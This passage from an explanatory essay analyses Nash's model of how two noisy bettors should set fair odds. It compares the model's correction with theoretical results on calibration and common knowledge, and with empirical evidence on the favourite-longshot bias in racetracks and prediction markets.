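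By the same rule, Bob should have withdrawn from the original bet, because he was selling at odds of 2.5. With that much noise, matches priced at 0.40 have an average true frequency of about 0.414, so sellers lose about 3.4 cents per dollar on them.

The rule is profitable only against someone who does not know it. Once both players follow it, the seller withdraws from every bet at odds above 2 and the buyer withdraws from every bet at odds below 2, so they bet only if the odds are exactly 2. To bet at other odds, they have to change how they set the price.

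### Giving the two numbers unequal weight

One remedy is to give more weight to the buyer's number, which is always the higher one. This raises the price and compensates the seller. Nash finds no formula for the right weight but calculates it numerically. At full noise, the buyer's number must get all the weight for true frequencies up to 0.50. With ε at 0.5, the weights for the same frequencies are about 0.64 on the buyer's number and 0.36 on the seller's. Bob and his friend would then bet at 0.43 (odds of about 2.34) instead of 0.40.

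Their first problem would be choosing the weights, because the right weights depend on the true frequency, T, when T is above 0.50. If T is 0.80 and ε is still 0.5, the right weight for the seller's number is about 0.47, not 0.36. The bettors would be averaging their guesses because they don't know T, so they couldn't calculate the right weights.

Even with suitable weights, the seller breaks even only on average over all the prices that a given true frequency can produce. At particular prices, one side still has an advantage. Suppose ε is 0.5 and the bettors use weights of 0.64 and 0.36 for matches with true frequencies up to 0.50. Among those priced at 0.20, the true frequency averages about 0.21, so the seller still loses about 5 cents per dollar. He would do better to decline these bets and accept others. Nash rejects reweighting as a lasting solution because it works only if both players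 accept every bet, and each can gain by being selective.

### The fair price

Nash's other remedy keeps the simple average but adds a correction that depends on the price itself. Take all the matches in which the two numbers average 0.20, and suppose the bettors trade at some other price r. The seller's average gain on these matches is

1 − (average true frequency of these matches)/r

Both sides break even when r equals the average true frequency of all the matches with the same agreed price. That average is therefore the fair price, and the fair odds are 1 divided by it. This is Whelan's definition of fair odds, applied to a group of matches that the bettors cannot tell apart by their price. Neither side has any reason to be selective, since both break even at every price. The result is the same whether they fix the stake or the number of tickets, because at a single price a dollar always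 buys the same number of tickets.

Nash writes the correction as an amount m to add to the agreed price C. For prices up to (1 − ε)/2, the formula in the paper's appendix is

m = C × [(ε − 2) ln(1 − ε) − (ε + 2) ln(1 + ε)] / [(ε + 1) ln(1 + ε) − (ε − 1) ln(1 − ε)]

With ε at 0.5, this covers prices up to 0.25. The logarithms are ln 1.5 = 0.40547 and ln 0.5 = −0.69315, and the calculation for a price of 0.20 is:

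- top of the fraction: 1.5 × 0.69315 − 2.5 × 0.40547 = 0.0261
- bottom of the fraction: 1.5 × 0.40547 − 0.5 × 0.69315 = 0.2616
- correction: 0.20 × 0.0261/0.2616 = 0.0199

The fair price is about 0.220, and the odds fall from 5.00 to 4.55. For prices above (1 + ε)/2, which is 0.75 here, C − 1 replaces C in front of the fraction. At a price of 0.80, the correction is −0.20 × 0.0261/0.2616, or −0.0199. The fair price is about 0.780, and the odds rise from 1.25 to 1.28.

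Adding m to C and simplifying gives a shorter version of the formula for low prices:

fair price = C × [−ln(1 − ε²)] / [(1 + ε) ln(1 + ε) + (1 − ε) ln(1 − ε)]

When ε is 0.5, every agreed price up to 0.25 is therefore too low by the same proportion, and the fair price is about 10% higher. Halving the noise to 0.25 reduces this difference to about 2%. For example, if the two bettors' probabilities average 0.20, the fair price is 0.204 instead of 0.220. For prices between 0.25 and 0.75, the true frequencies that could produce a given price lie on both sides of 0.50, where the rule for the noise changes, so the figures for 0.40 and 0.60 below come from averaging those frequencies directly.

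| Agreed price | Odds at that price | Fair price if ε = 0.5 | Fair odds | Seller's average gain per dollar without the correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 10.00 | 0.110 | 9.09 | −10.0 cents |
| 0.20 | 5.00 | 0.220 | 4.55 | −10.0 cents |
| 0.40 | 2.50 | 0.414 | 2.42 | −3.4 cents |
| 0.50 | 2.00 | 0.500 | 2.00 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 1.67 | 0.586 | 1.71 | +2.3 cents |
| 0.80 | 1.25 | 0.780 | 1.28 | +2.5 cents |
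| 0.90 | 1.11 | 0.890 | 1.12 | +1.1 cents |

The corrections to the prices of a claim and its negation always cancel, so the two fair prices still add up to 1. For example, if a home win is priced at 0.20 and "no home win" at 0.80, the first price goes up by as much as the second goes down.

Bob and his friend could do slightly better than this table because they know both numbers, not just their average. Numbers of 0.30 and 0.50 are possible only if the true frequency is at least 0.333, whereas an average of 0.40 alone could come from a frequency as low as 0.267. Under the same noise assumptions, the average true frequency is about 0.419 given both numbers, compared with 0.414 given only their average.

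Fair odds are thus shorter than the simple average implies for an underdog (the less likely winner) and longer for a favourite. One passage of the paper mistakenly describes favourites as having odds above 2 and underdogs as having odds below 2, but the paper's figures and its other statements of the result use the correct ranges.

Nash describes the correction as a wedge between fair odds and the odds that match the true frequency. The wedge appears if one groups matches by their true frequency. When the true frequency is 0.10 and ε is 0.5, the two bettors' probabilities average 0.10, but the corrected price averages 0.11. Tickets on these longshots are too expensive, and the seller gains about 5 cents per dollar on them. Tickets on favourites with a true frequency of 0.90 are too cheap, selling for 0.89 on average. This resembles the favourite-longshot bias, in which betting odds overvalue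 unlikely outcomes and undervalue likely ones. Nash suggests that noise may help to cause this bias in real markets.

But grouping the matches by their corrected price removes the wedge. The matches priced at 0.11 include some with a true frequency of 0.10 and others with true frequencies as high as 0.20, and overall 11% of them end in a home win. The seller's gains on the longest shots offset his losses on the better teams that the bettors underrated.

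## Which assumptions make fair odds differ from the true frequency?

In Nash's model, betting at the simple average is unfair in two ways. At a given true frequency, the seller loses on average if the buyer always stakes a dollar. At any agreed price other than 0.50, the average true frequency differs from the price, so one side has an edge. Changing the assumptions one at a time shows that these two results depend on different ones.

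### Who puts up the fixed dollar

The seller's loss at a given true frequency depends on fixing the buyer's stake, and it turns into a gain if the bettors fix the seller's possible loss instead. Suppose the true frequency T is 0.50 and the noise ε is 0.5:

| What the bettors fix at 1 dollar | Seller's average gain at price q | Seller's average gain over all prices |
|---|---|---|
| The buyer's stake | 1 − T/q | −4.6 cents |
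| The payout (one ticket) | q − T | 0 |
| The seller's possible loss | (1 − T)/(1 − q) − 1 | +4.6 cents |

The last row mirrors the first because a seller who risks a dollar is in effect betting it that the home team won't win. He sells 2.5 tickets at a price of 0.60 but only 1.67 at 0.40, so he now sells more when tickets are overpriced.

Even when bettors trade one ticket per match, a price of 0.20 is 2 cents too low and a price of 0.80 is 2 cents too high. Bob would still earn about 0.7 cents a match by using his withdrawal rule against a friend who never withdraws, compared with 2.4 cents when the buyer stakes a dollar. Aldous and Bruss's finding that equally noisy bettors break even holds even if the bettors' errors are related, but it assumes that both accept every bet.

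### Unbiased numbers and calibrated numbers

The edge at a given price is a case of regression to the mean. An unusually low price is often low partly because the bettors' errors happened to lower it, so the true frequency tends to be closer to the average for all matches. Geneticists meet the same problem, also known as the winner's curse, when they test many variants at once. *SumVg* explains that the variants that stand out may have been "lucky", with true effects less extreme than the measured ones.

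In Nash's model, the true frequency averages 0.50 over all matches. A straight line fitted to predict the agreed price from the true frequency has a slope of 1, because the price is unbiased. A line fitted to predict the true frequency from the price has a slope of 1/(1 + ε²/6), or 0.96 when ε is 0.5, so it predicts a true frequency of 0.212 for a price of 0.20. The exact average true frequency at that price is slightly higher, 0.220, because the relationship is not quite linear. Nash's correction replaces the agreed price with this exact average, so the corrected price is calibrated.

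A bettor could make the same kind of correction from experience. Aldous and Bruss suggest that a bettor who finds that only 15% of the events he gave a 20% chance happen should say 15% the next time he would have said 20%. But if both bettors correct their own numbers before averaging them, the average needs a correction in the opposite direction.

Suppose Bob and his friend each recall five past matches like this one, as in Zhu and colleagues' sampling theory. Bob remembers one home win and his friend remembers two. If they report these proportions, 0.20 and 0.40, the price is 0.30. Together they have recalled three home wins in ten matches. If all true frequencies are equally common, Laplace's rule of succession gives a fair price of (3 + 1)/(10 + 2), or 0.333, so the price should be closer to 0.50.

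Suppose each man first applies Laplace's rule to his own five matches. Bob says 2/7, or 0.286, and his friend says 3/7, or 0.429. Each number is calibrated, and their average is 0.357. The fair price is still 0.333, because together they have recalled the same ten matches as before, so this time the price should move down from the average, away from 0.50. Each man pulled his number towards 0.50 by the amount that suits a sample of five, which is more than a sample of ten needs.

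Satopää and Ungar (2015), in *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts*, prove more generally that any weighted average of different calibrated forecasts is uncalibrated and too close to the base rate, the overall frequency of the outcome. Their proof extends a 2010 result by Ranjan and Gneiting. Forecasters often respond by extremizing, which means pushing the average towards 0 or 1, whichever is nearer. Satopää and Ungar show that this can make the forecast worse. If it rains on 20% of days and the average forecast is 0.30, extremizing lowers the forecast towards 0, but the better forecast is above 0.30, further from the base rate.

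So the direction of the adjustment depends on whether people's probability estimates are unbiased or calibrated. The experiments on repeated judgements favoured the theory in which people correct for small samples. If Bob and his friend fully correct for them, Nash's adjustment would raise a price that is already too high.

### How common long shots are

Regression to the mean also depends on where the mean is. Nash treats all true frequencies between 0 and 1 as equally common, which puts the average at 0.50. This assumption suits contests between two sides, but in a ten-horse race the average is 0.10, so a price of 0.20 is above average.

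For low prices it is easy to try other spreads. Let u be the ratio of the agreed price C to the true frequency. In Nash's model u averages 1 and has the same distribution for every true frequency up to 0.50. If the density of true frequencies is proportional to 1/T^k, then

fair price = C × (average of u^(k−2)) / (average of u^(k−1))

With k at 0 this is Nash's flat spread. With k at 2, the top of the fraction is 1 and the bottom is the average of u, which is also 1, so the agreed price is already fair. With k at 3, the fraction is 1 divided by the average of u², which comes to 1/(1 + ε²/6). The results for an agreed price of 0.20 with ε at 0.5 are:

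| Density of true frequencies | Fair price | Fair odds | Seller's average gain per dollar at odds of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional to T | 0.232 | 4.32 | −15.9 cents |
| Flat | 0.220 | 4.55 | −10.0 cents |
| Proportional to 1/T | 0.209 | 4.78 | −4.6 cents |
| Proportional to 1/T² | 0.200 | 5.00 | 0 |
| Proportional to 1/T³ | 0.192 | 5.21 | +4.0 cents |

(The steeper spreads need a cut-off somewhere near zero, since they would otherwise contain infinitely many long shots. Any cut-off below 0.133 leaves these figures unchanged.)

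A density of 1/T² makes matches with a true frequency of 0.10 four times as common as those at 0.20. Higher frequencies produce larger errors, but under this density they are just rare enough to offset that. If long shots are even more common than this, the seller has the advantage at long odds and the correction reverses.

A narrow spread of true frequencies has a much larger effect. Suppose the two friends bet only on fairly even matches, whose true frequencies are spread evenly between 0.30 and 0.60. A price of 0.20 must then be too low. With the same noise, matches at that price have an average true frequency of 0.33, so fair odds are about 3 instead of 5.

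The flat spread would not produce Nash's correction at 0.20 if the noise did not grow with the true frequency. If each number could miss by up to 0.10 in either direction whatever the true frequency, a price of 0.20 would be as likely to come from a match at 0.15 as from one at 0.25, and it would be fair. This follows the pattern of a result called Tweedie's formula, which *Review and further developments in statistical corrections for Winner’s Curse* gives for a measurement z with bell-shaped noise, in units where the noise has a variance of 1:

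average true value = z + slope of ln p(z)

Here p(z) is the density of the measured values. Where measured values are equally common, the slope is zero and no correction is needed. Where lower values are rarer than higher ones, the slope is positive and the correction is upwards.

The formula requires no knowledge of how the true values are distributed. This would help a bettor like Bob, who can record agreed prices but never sees a true frequency. He would still need to know how noisy the prices are. Torres (2026), in *Tweedie Calculus*, works out when similar formulas exist for other kinds of noise.

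### Bettors who learn from each other's numbers

After Bob opens the box and sees his friend's 0.50, he still judges the bet by his own 0.30, even though he has no reason to think his friend is less informed or less competent. If he also knew that both numbers were noisy, he would have no reason to trust his own more than his friend's.

Aumann (1976) proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* that if two people start with the same probabilities, and their current probabilities for a claim are common knowledge, those current probabilities must be equal. A fact is common knowledge if both people know it, both know that they both know it, and so on.

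The proof starts with all the possibilities that the two people's common knowledge leaves open. One person's private information divides these into blocks, and her probability for the claim must be the same in every block, since otherwise it would not be common knowledge. If it is 0.30 in every block, it is 0.30 over all the blocks together. The same argument applies to the other person. Both started with the same probabilities, so they must give the claim the same probability over the whole set.

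Aumann illustrates this with a coin of unknown bias, where both people treat every bias as equally likely. Each privately sees one toss. One toss lands heads and the other tails, so their probabilities for heads next time are 2/3 and 1/3. Once they tell each other these numbers, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2. If neither knows how many tosses the other has seen, one exchange may not be enough, but they will eventually agree if they keep exchanging their updated numbers.

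Two people can know each other's probabilities for a claim and still disagree. In Aumann's example, there are four equally likely cases, and the claim is true in cases 1 and 4. One person, here called Ann, learns only whether the case is one of the first two. The other, here called Ben, learns only whether it is case 4. In case 1, Ann's probability is 1/2 and Ben's is 1/3, and each knows the other's number. But Ben cannot rule out case 3, in which Ann would not know his number, so the numbers are not common knowledge.

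Unlike noisy bettors, the people in Aumann's model calculate without error. Aumann accepted that people who respect each other may still disagree because they suspect each other of errors, though he had systematic biases in mind. Hanson (2003), in *For Bayesian wannabes, are disagreements not about information?*, considers people who share a starting point but lack the computing power to reason perfectly. If they agree that their estimates satisfy certain simple consistency conditions, they can knowingly disagree about a claim only if they also disagree about an average error. That average does not depend on the state of the world, so news about the teams would not explain the disagreement. To stay at 0.30, Bob would need a view about his own or his friend's average error that his friend rejects. Nash's story gives him no reason to hold such a view, since both men's numbers are right on average.

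If the two men know the amount of noise and treat all true frequencies as equally common, both should adopt 0.419, the estimate their two numbers jointly imply, so Bob should refuse to sell at 0.40.

Milgrom and Stokey (1982), in *Information trade and common knowledge*, reach a similar conclusion about trade. They assume that traders have no reason to trade before they receive private information, that none of them likes risk, and that they agree on how to interpret the information. If it is common knowledge that everyone accepts a trade, everyone must be indifferent to it, and traders who strictly dislike risk will not trade. As in Morris's model, each trader treats the others' willingness to bet as bad news about their own side of the bet.

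Their example shows how far this reasoning has to go. A buyer and a seller can make an even-money bet on a claim, and there are five possible signals, with these joint probabilities:

| Signal | Claim true | Claim false |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.20 |

The buyer can't distinguish 1 from 2 or 3 from 4. The seller can't distinguish 2 from 3 or 4 from 5. The signal is 3, so the buyer gives the claim a probability of 2/3 and the seller gives it 1/3. If each considers only their own information, both accept. They still accept if they think one step ahead. The buyer sees that the seller's own information would favour accepting at either 3 or 4, so she seems to learn nothing from his acceptance.

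But the seller would refuse at signal 1. A buyer who knows the signal is 1 or 2 can therefore infer from the seller's acceptance that it is 2, where the claim is probably false, so she refuses. The buyer would also refuse at signal 5, so a seller who knows the signal is 4 or 5 can infer from her acceptance that it is 4, where the claim is probably true, and he refuses too. That leaves only signal 3, where the true chance is 50%, so both expect to break even and even a slight dislike of risk would stop the bet. *Don't Bet on It* (Geanakoplos and Sebenius, 1982) reaches a similar conclusion by a different route. It shows that when people who start with the same probabilities discuss whether a bet is acceptable, they reveal enough to make it unacceptable.

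These theorems point to a tension in Nash's account of how the odds become fair. To want the bet, each man has to believe his own probability, but to accept the correction, he has to believe that matches with their average price come out differently from what that probability implies. Someone who fully understood the correction would adopt the fair price as his own probability, and would then have no financial reason to bet at it. People could still bet without contradicting the theorems. Morris's bettors sometimes do because they start with different probabilities, and Bob and his friend could bet for fun.

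### Shared errors and larger crowds

Nash also assumes that the two men's errors are independent. Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2014), in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, find this kind of model implausible for forecasters in general. In such a model, everyone observes a true probability with independent noise, as if they were all applying the same method to the same data and making many small mistakes. They think people differ mainly because they have, or use, different information. Their objection applies less to Nash's bettors, who have read the same news and differ only because their brains process it noisily. It would apply more if Bob had followed the injuries while his friend studied the league table.

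Nobody can tell from the numbers alone which situation applies. In an example from Satopää and colleagues, someone picks a coin at random from a basket with one fair coin and one two-headed coin. Two people each see a toss land heads, and both give a probability of 2/3 that the coin is two-headed. The right combined probability is 2/3 if they saw the same toss and 4/5 if they saw different tosses.

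When differences come from noise, more bettors make the average price more accurate. With ε at 0.5 and a flat spread, matches that one bettor puts at 0.20 have an average true frequency of 0.243. The average true frequency is 0.220 for matches where two bettors average 0.20, and about 0.203 where ten do. This is consistent with Hora's result, cited in *Forecast combinations* (2022), that averaging can improve calibration when the individual forecasts are overconfident. Nash also expects the noise to vanish as the number of gamblers grows, if the beliefs nearest the median set the odds.

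That holds only if the errors are independent. If any two bettors' errors have a correlation of 0.5, perhaps because all the bettors misread the same team news, the average of a million numbers is as noisy as the average of two independent ones. A large market could then need almost the same correction as a bet between Bob and his friend.

### The part that holds for any spread of matches

Unbiased prices cannot also be calibrated at every price unless they contain no noise, whatever the shape of the noise or the spread of true frequencies. If prices are unbiased, the average of price × T equals the average of T². If they are calibrated, it equals the average of the squared price. When both are true,

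average of (price − T)² = average of price² − 2 × average of (price × T) + average of T² = 0

so the price always equals the true frequency. With noisy but unbiased prices, there must therefore be some prices at which one side has an edge. Even the 1/T² spread only moves the problem elsewhere, to prices near the cut-off and to favourites.

This general result does not determine which prices need correcting or in which direction. Nash's rule, that fair odds are shorter for underdogs and longer for favourites, also depends on the assumptions about noise and the mix of matches.

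## Do betting markets show the predicted pattern, and what else could cause it?

Economists don't observe true frequencies in real markets, so they group bets by their odds instead. Nash's corrected prices show no bias when grouped this way, but real bets usually show a favourite-longshot bias, in which people who back longshots lose a larger share of their money than people who back favourites.

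### How to measure the bias

The simplest way to check prices is to group tickets sold at about the same price and compare that price with the share that won. Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2026), in *Makers and Takers*, give the example of a 5-cent ticket that wins 3% of the time, which makes it 2 cents too expensive. The other method is to compare returns, the average gain or loss per dollar staked. Buyers of the 5-cent ticket lose 40% of their money on average. A 95-cent ticket that wins 98% of the time is 3 cents too cheap, a larger error, but its buyers gain only about 3%.

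When researchers average over many markets, the two methods can even give opposite answers about who gains. Suppose one ticket costs 1 cent and never wins, and another costs 8 cents and wins 10% of the time. On average, the tickets are half a cent too cheap, but the average return is -37.5%.

Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, uses one number for a whole range of prices, the slope b in this equation:

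ln(share that won / share that lost) = a + b × ln(price / (1 − price))

If a is 0 and b is 1, the prices are calibrated. A slope b above 1 indicates the favourite-longshot bias, and b below 1 indicates its reverse. If a is 0, tickets priced at 0.20 win about 7% of the time when b is 1.83 and about 28% when b is 0.69.

Before Nash's correction, matches priced at 0.20 have an average true frequency of 0.220 when ε is 0.5, which corresponds to a slope of about 0.91. The correction raises the slope to 1. So with Nash's even spread of true frequencies, the noise model predicts either no bias or a mild reversed one. (Uncorrected prices could show the usual bias if extreme longshots were common enough.)

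### From racetracks to prediction exchanges

Snowberg and Wolfers (2010), in *Explaining the Favorite-Longshot Bias*, credit Griffith with first noticing the pattern in 1949 and find that it has been stable since. Their data cover every horse that ran in an American race between 1992 and 2001, which comes to 6.4 million starts. Bets at odds of 100/1 or longer lost about 61% of the money staked, random bets lost 23%, and bets on the favourite in every race lost 5.5%. At 100/1, which is 101 in decimal odds, a loss of 61% means the horse wins about once in 260 races.

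Snowberg and Wolfers find the same pattern in 2.7 million starts in Australia and 380,000 in Britain. British bookmakers set their own odds, whereas American tracks use pari-mutuel betting, in which the track pools all the bets, takes a cut and divides the rest among the winners, so the bias does not depend on a bookmaker. They mention only two exceptions in the racing literature, studies by Busche and Hall in 1988 and Busche in 1994, which found no bias in 5,343 races in Hong Kong and 1,738 in Japan.

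On prediction exchanges, people trade tickets on elections, sport, the weather and other events. Bürgi and colleagues collected 313,972 prices from Kalshi, a licensed American exchange, counting both sides of each trade. The prices date from 2021 to April 2025. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026), in *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, analysed 588 million trades made on Polymarket, a larger exchange, between November 2022 and March 2026.

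| Market | Return on longshots | Return on favourites |
|---|---|---|
| US racetracks | −61% (odds of 100/1 or longer) | −5.5% (favourite in each race) |
| Kalshi, after fees | Below −60% (10 cents or less) | Small gains (above 50 cents) |
| Polymarket, every dollar counts equally | −19.3% (below 10 cents) | +0.8% (90 cents or more) |
| Polymarket, every market counts equally | −6.3% | +0.3% |
| Polymarket, every event counts equally | +4.1% | +0.4% |

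The three Polymarket rows describe the same purchases. One event, such as a presidential election, may contain a separate market for each candidate. Longshots did worse in events with many markets and in events that attracted the most longshot money, so the loss becomes a gain when every event has the same weight. The 19.3% loss is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from −47% to +8%. With every market weighted equally, Polymarket's longshots won 0.24 percentage points more often than their prices implied, although their average return was negative.

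The bias also varies by subject. In Polymarket's political markets, longshots lost an average of 16% when each market counted equally and 46% when each dollar did. In sport, the average returns on longshots were positive by both measures, though neither differed clearly from zero. Le, who used 292 million trades from both exchanges, found slopes on Kalshi of up to 1.83 in politics but close to 1 for sport in the last week before the result.

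Weather markets sometimes show the reverse, with favourites overpriced. Le's slopes for Kalshi weather markets ran from 0.69 to 0.97 in the last two days. Qiu and Qiu (2026), in *Time-Varying Favorite-Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets*, also found that favourites were overpriced in the final 12 hours of markets on daily maximum temperatures. But Bürgi and colleagues, who took at most one price per contract per day, found the usual bias in Kalshi's climate and weather markets.

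Averaged over all subjects on Kalshi, Le's slope also rises with time to expiry, from 0.99 in the last hour to 1.32 more than a month ahead. In *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays*, Moshrefi (2026) also found that calibration changed with time to expiry in 23 million trades on the winners of sports matches. Bürgi and colleagues cite a 2013 study by Page and Clemen, who found the bias on an older exchange, InTrade, only in contracts far from closing. Page and Clemen suggested that traders discount distant payments. Someone who could earn interest elsewhere will not pay 97 cents today for a 0.97 chance of a dollar next year. Betting against a longshot also ties up nearly a dollar per ticket, so few people do it and the longshot stays expensive. The delay in payment can't explain the results on Kalshi, where the bias persisted in the last ten days. A 2019 study by Berg and Rietz found no bias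 on another older exchange, the Iowa Electronic Markets.

### A taste for risk, or misjudged chances

One long-standing explanation is that bettors like risk. They know a longshot's chances and accept a lower average return for the possibility of a large win. Another is that bettors misjudge probabilities. In laboratory experiments, people distinguish poorly between small and tiny chances, so they may pay about the same for a ticket with a 1 in 100 chance as for one with a 1 in 300 chance. Both theories predict that bets on longshots lose more on average, a pattern that adjusted noisy prices do not produce.

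Data on which horse wins cannot distinguish between the two theories, because each can explain any pattern of returns, one by bettors' taste for risk and the other by their misjudgement. Snowberg and Wolfers therefore looked at combined bets, such as the exacta, in which the bettor names the first two horses in order.

Suppose one horse has decimal odds of 5 and another has 10, so their prices are 0.20 and 0.10. If bettors judge the two parts of an exacta separately, the second horse's chance of coming second after the first has won is 0.10/0.80, or 0.125. The exacta should cost 0.20 × 0.125 = 0.025, giving odds of 40. The exacta in the reverse order should cost 0.10 × 0.20/0.90, or about 0.022, giving odds of 45. Snowberg and Wolfers report average odds of 40 and 45 for such pairs. Bettors with a taste for long odds would have accepted shorter odds on both exactas, as they do on a single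 horse at 40.

The misjudgement theory came closer to the actual price than the theory based on a taste for risk in 58% of 197,551 exactas and 71% of 137,756 trifectas, in which the bettor names the first three horses in order. Neither theory explained the longest odds well, but the result is strong evidence that a taste for risk is not the main cause. It also weakens Nash's suggestion that such a taste, added to noisy probabilities, might explain why longshot bettors do worse.

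The Kalshi data provide a closer test of noise. Bürgi and colleagues modelled traders whose beliefs about an event with true probability T are scattered around an average:

average belief = T + β × (0.5 − T)

When β is zero, traders disagree but are right on average, as Nash assumes. In that version, traders who post offers should profit from those who accept them, and profit most on cheap tickets. But both groups lost money on tickets costing 10 cents or less. The versions that fitted best had β between 0.06 and 0.12. When β is 0.09, traders on average believe that an event with a true probability of 0.05 has a probability of about 0.09.

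Costello and Watts's formula for misread memories has the same form, with β equal to twice the chance of misreading a memory. β would be 0.09 if people misread about one memory in 22. Noise could therefore still cause the bias, but only if it pushes the average judgement towards 0.50, as in the experiments on repeated judgements. Such noise is also a form of misjudgement, so the two explanations would no longer be alternatives.

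### Insiders and pooled information

The economist Hyun Song Shin proposed in 1991 that bookmakers shorten the odds on longshots to protect themselves from insiders, customers who know the result but whom the bookmaker can't identify. Suppose ordinary customers stake 5 dollars on a horse with a 0.05 chance and 80 dollars on one with a 0.80 chance, while insiders have 2 dollars and always bet them on the winner. On the longshot, the bookmaker takes in 5.10 dollars on average, but if it wins he pays out on 7 dollars of bets. To break even he must charge about 0.069 a ticket, so ordinary customers lose 27% on average. On the favourite, the same 2 dollars make little difference, and he breaks even at a price of 0.804.

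Unlike Nash's model, Shin's requires unequal information, and it predicts a larger bias where insiders are more common. Shin's model can't be the whole explanation, because the bias is just as evident at American racetracks, where no bookmaker sets the odds. Bartlett (2026, *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets*) found signs of informed trading in 41.6 million Kalshi trades, especially in markets on a single name. But traders also bet too much on "yes" in markets that mostly end in "no", and the professionals on the other side earned enough from this to cover their losses to informed traders. This overbetting would make many longshots too expensive even without insiders.

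Marco Ottaviani and Peter Norman Sørensen offered an explanation of the bias in pooled betting based on bettors' private information. Suppose two horses start out level, and each bettor has an independent tip that is right 60% of the time. They all bet a dollar at the same moment, without seeing each other's bets. If 6 out of 10 back the first horse, its price is 0.60. But it has two more tips than its rival, and each multiplies the ratio of its chance of winning to its chance of losing by 0.60/0.40, so its true chance is 0.69 and it is underpriced. If 60 out of 100 back it, the price is still 0.60, but twenty surplus tips make it almost certain to win. If the tips are right only 52% of the time, 6 backers out of 10 imply a chance of just 0.54, so the bias reverses and the favourite is overpriced.

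Ottaviani and Sørensen predict that the bias grows with the number of informed bettors, whereas Nash expects the effect of noise to shrink as the number of traders grows. On Polymarket, longshots lost 4% in the quarter of cases with the least previous trading and 29% in the quarter with the most, which Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe note fits Ottaviani and Sørensen's prediction. On Kalshi, the bias was slightly larger in the fifth of contracts with the lowest volume and otherwise varied little. Neither result suggests that the bias vanishes in large markets. However, volume is only a rough guide to the number of independent bettors, and people on these exchanges can see the current price before they trade, which weakens the mechanism Ottaviani and Sørensen propose.

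### Fees

Whelan's *How Do Prediction Market Fees Affect Prices and Participants?* shows that fees can make returns on cheap tickets look worse. During the period that Bürgi and colleagues studied, a Kalshi trader who accepted an offer at price P paid a fee of 0.07 × P × (1 − P) per ticket. This fee was 6.7% of the price of a 5-cent ticket and 0.35% of the price of a 95-cent ticket.

Fees also allow pricing errors to persist. Freeman, Pennock and colleagues (2021) point out in *Towards a Theory of Confidence in Market-Based Predictions* that if every trade costs 5%, nobody can profit from correcting a price that is off by less than 5%. But fees alone do not determine whether a price will be too high or too low, and Kalshi's fees are far too small to explain losses of 60%. In Polymarket's markets without reported fees, bets on longshots still lost 5% when each market was weighted equally and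 21% when each dollar was weighted equally.

A racetrack's cut lowers the payout on every winning bet by the same proportion, so by itself it can't make longshots worse bets than favourites. But *The Favorite Longshot Midas* (2018) argues that the cut gives American tracks a reason to mislead their customers. Uninformed bettors who trust misleading odds back the wrong horses, better-informed bettors then bet against them, and the track takes its cut of those bets too. This explanation requires neither a taste for risk nor a general tendency to misjudge small chances.

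### Is the price the traders' average belief?

All these explanations concern the gap between prices and what actually happens. Prices may also differ from what traders believe on average. Charles Manski showed in 2006 that this can happen even if everyone trades on honest beliefs. In his model, traders care only about expected gain, so they stake all their money on whichever side looks better. If all have the same amount, and y is the share who buy at price p, the market needs as many tickets for the claim as against it:

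y/p = (1 − y)/(1 − p), so y = p

The price therefore equals the share of traders whose belief is above it. *Condorcet Markets* (Airiau, Dupuis and Grossi, 2023) proves a general version of this result.

Suppose five traders have a dollar each and give the claim probabilities of 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.50 and 0.60, which average 0.28. At a price of 0.40, the two most confident traders buy five tickets with their 2 dollars, and the other three buy five opposing tickets at 0.60 with their 3 dollars. The two sides match, so the market price is 0.40. Someone who knew only this price could conclude little about the average. If the 40% of traders above the price were barely above it and the rest gave the claim a probability of zero, the average would be about 0.16. If the 40% were certain the claim was true and the rest were barely below the price, it would be about 0.64. At a price of p, the average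 can lie anywhere between p² and 2p − p².

Justin Wolfers and Eric Zitzewitz replied in 2006 that traders don't usually stake everything. If they value money by its logarithm, as Bernoulli proposed, a trader with wealth w and belief b will buy

w × (b − p) / (p × (1 − p))

tickets, where a negative number means selling. With equal wealth, purchases and sales balance only if the differences b − p add up to zero, so the price is the average belief. For the five traders it is 0.28.

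The reply depends on traders having logarithmic utility. Bürgi and colleagues cite a 2017 proof by He and Treich that the result fails for every other utility function in the same family, in which people risk a constant share of their wealth. Pennock and Wellman (1997), in *Representing Aggregate Belief through the Competitive Equilibrium of a Securities Market*, consider traders whose caution doesn't depend on how rich they are. The price is then a kind of geometric average of their beliefs, about 0.22 for the same five beliefs. So the same beliefs can produce prices of 0.22, 0.28 or 0.40, depending only on how much people stake. Wolfers and Zitzewitz found that the difference is usually small in practice but grows when traders disagree widely.

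Nash sides with Manski, because fair odds for noisy bettors differ from their average belief. His expectation that the difference fades in large markets is correct if everyone buys one ticket. But if everyone stakes one dollar, Manski's rule applies, and noise distorts the price however many traders there are. Suppose a very large crowd has Nash's unbiased noise, with ε at 0.5:

| True frequency | Price if everyone stakes a dollar | Buyer's average return |
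|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.071 | −30% |
| 0.20 | 0.250 | −20% |
| 0.50 | 0.500 | 0 |
| 0.80 | 0.750 | +7% |
| 0.95 | 0.929 | +2% |

At a true frequency of 0.20, for example, beliefs are spread evenly between 0.10 and 0.30, and a quarter of them are above 0.25. This produces a real favourite-longshot bias, with large losses on longshots and small gains on favourites, even though no bettor's probability is biased. Le suggests a similar cause for the compressed prices in political markets, where confident partisans on both sides place large bets that pull the price towards 0.50.

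Bürgi and colleagues' evidence against unbiased disagreement does not cover this case, because their model assumes that every trader buys the same number of tickets. Trading records show how much each account stakes but not what its owner believes, so it is hard to use them to distinguish traders whose beliefs are noisy but unbiased from traders who overrate small chances.

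## Can a bet or a score reveal what someone believes?

A market price depends on how much people stake as well as on what they believe. In de Finetti's procedure for measuring one person's credence, that person does not choose the stake.

### Naming a price without knowing the side

Mr B names a price for a ticket. Ms A then decides whether he has to buy or sell at that price, and how many tickets. Nau (1999), in *The Aggregation of Imprecise Probabilities*, writes the result in symbols:

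B's gain = α × (E − p)

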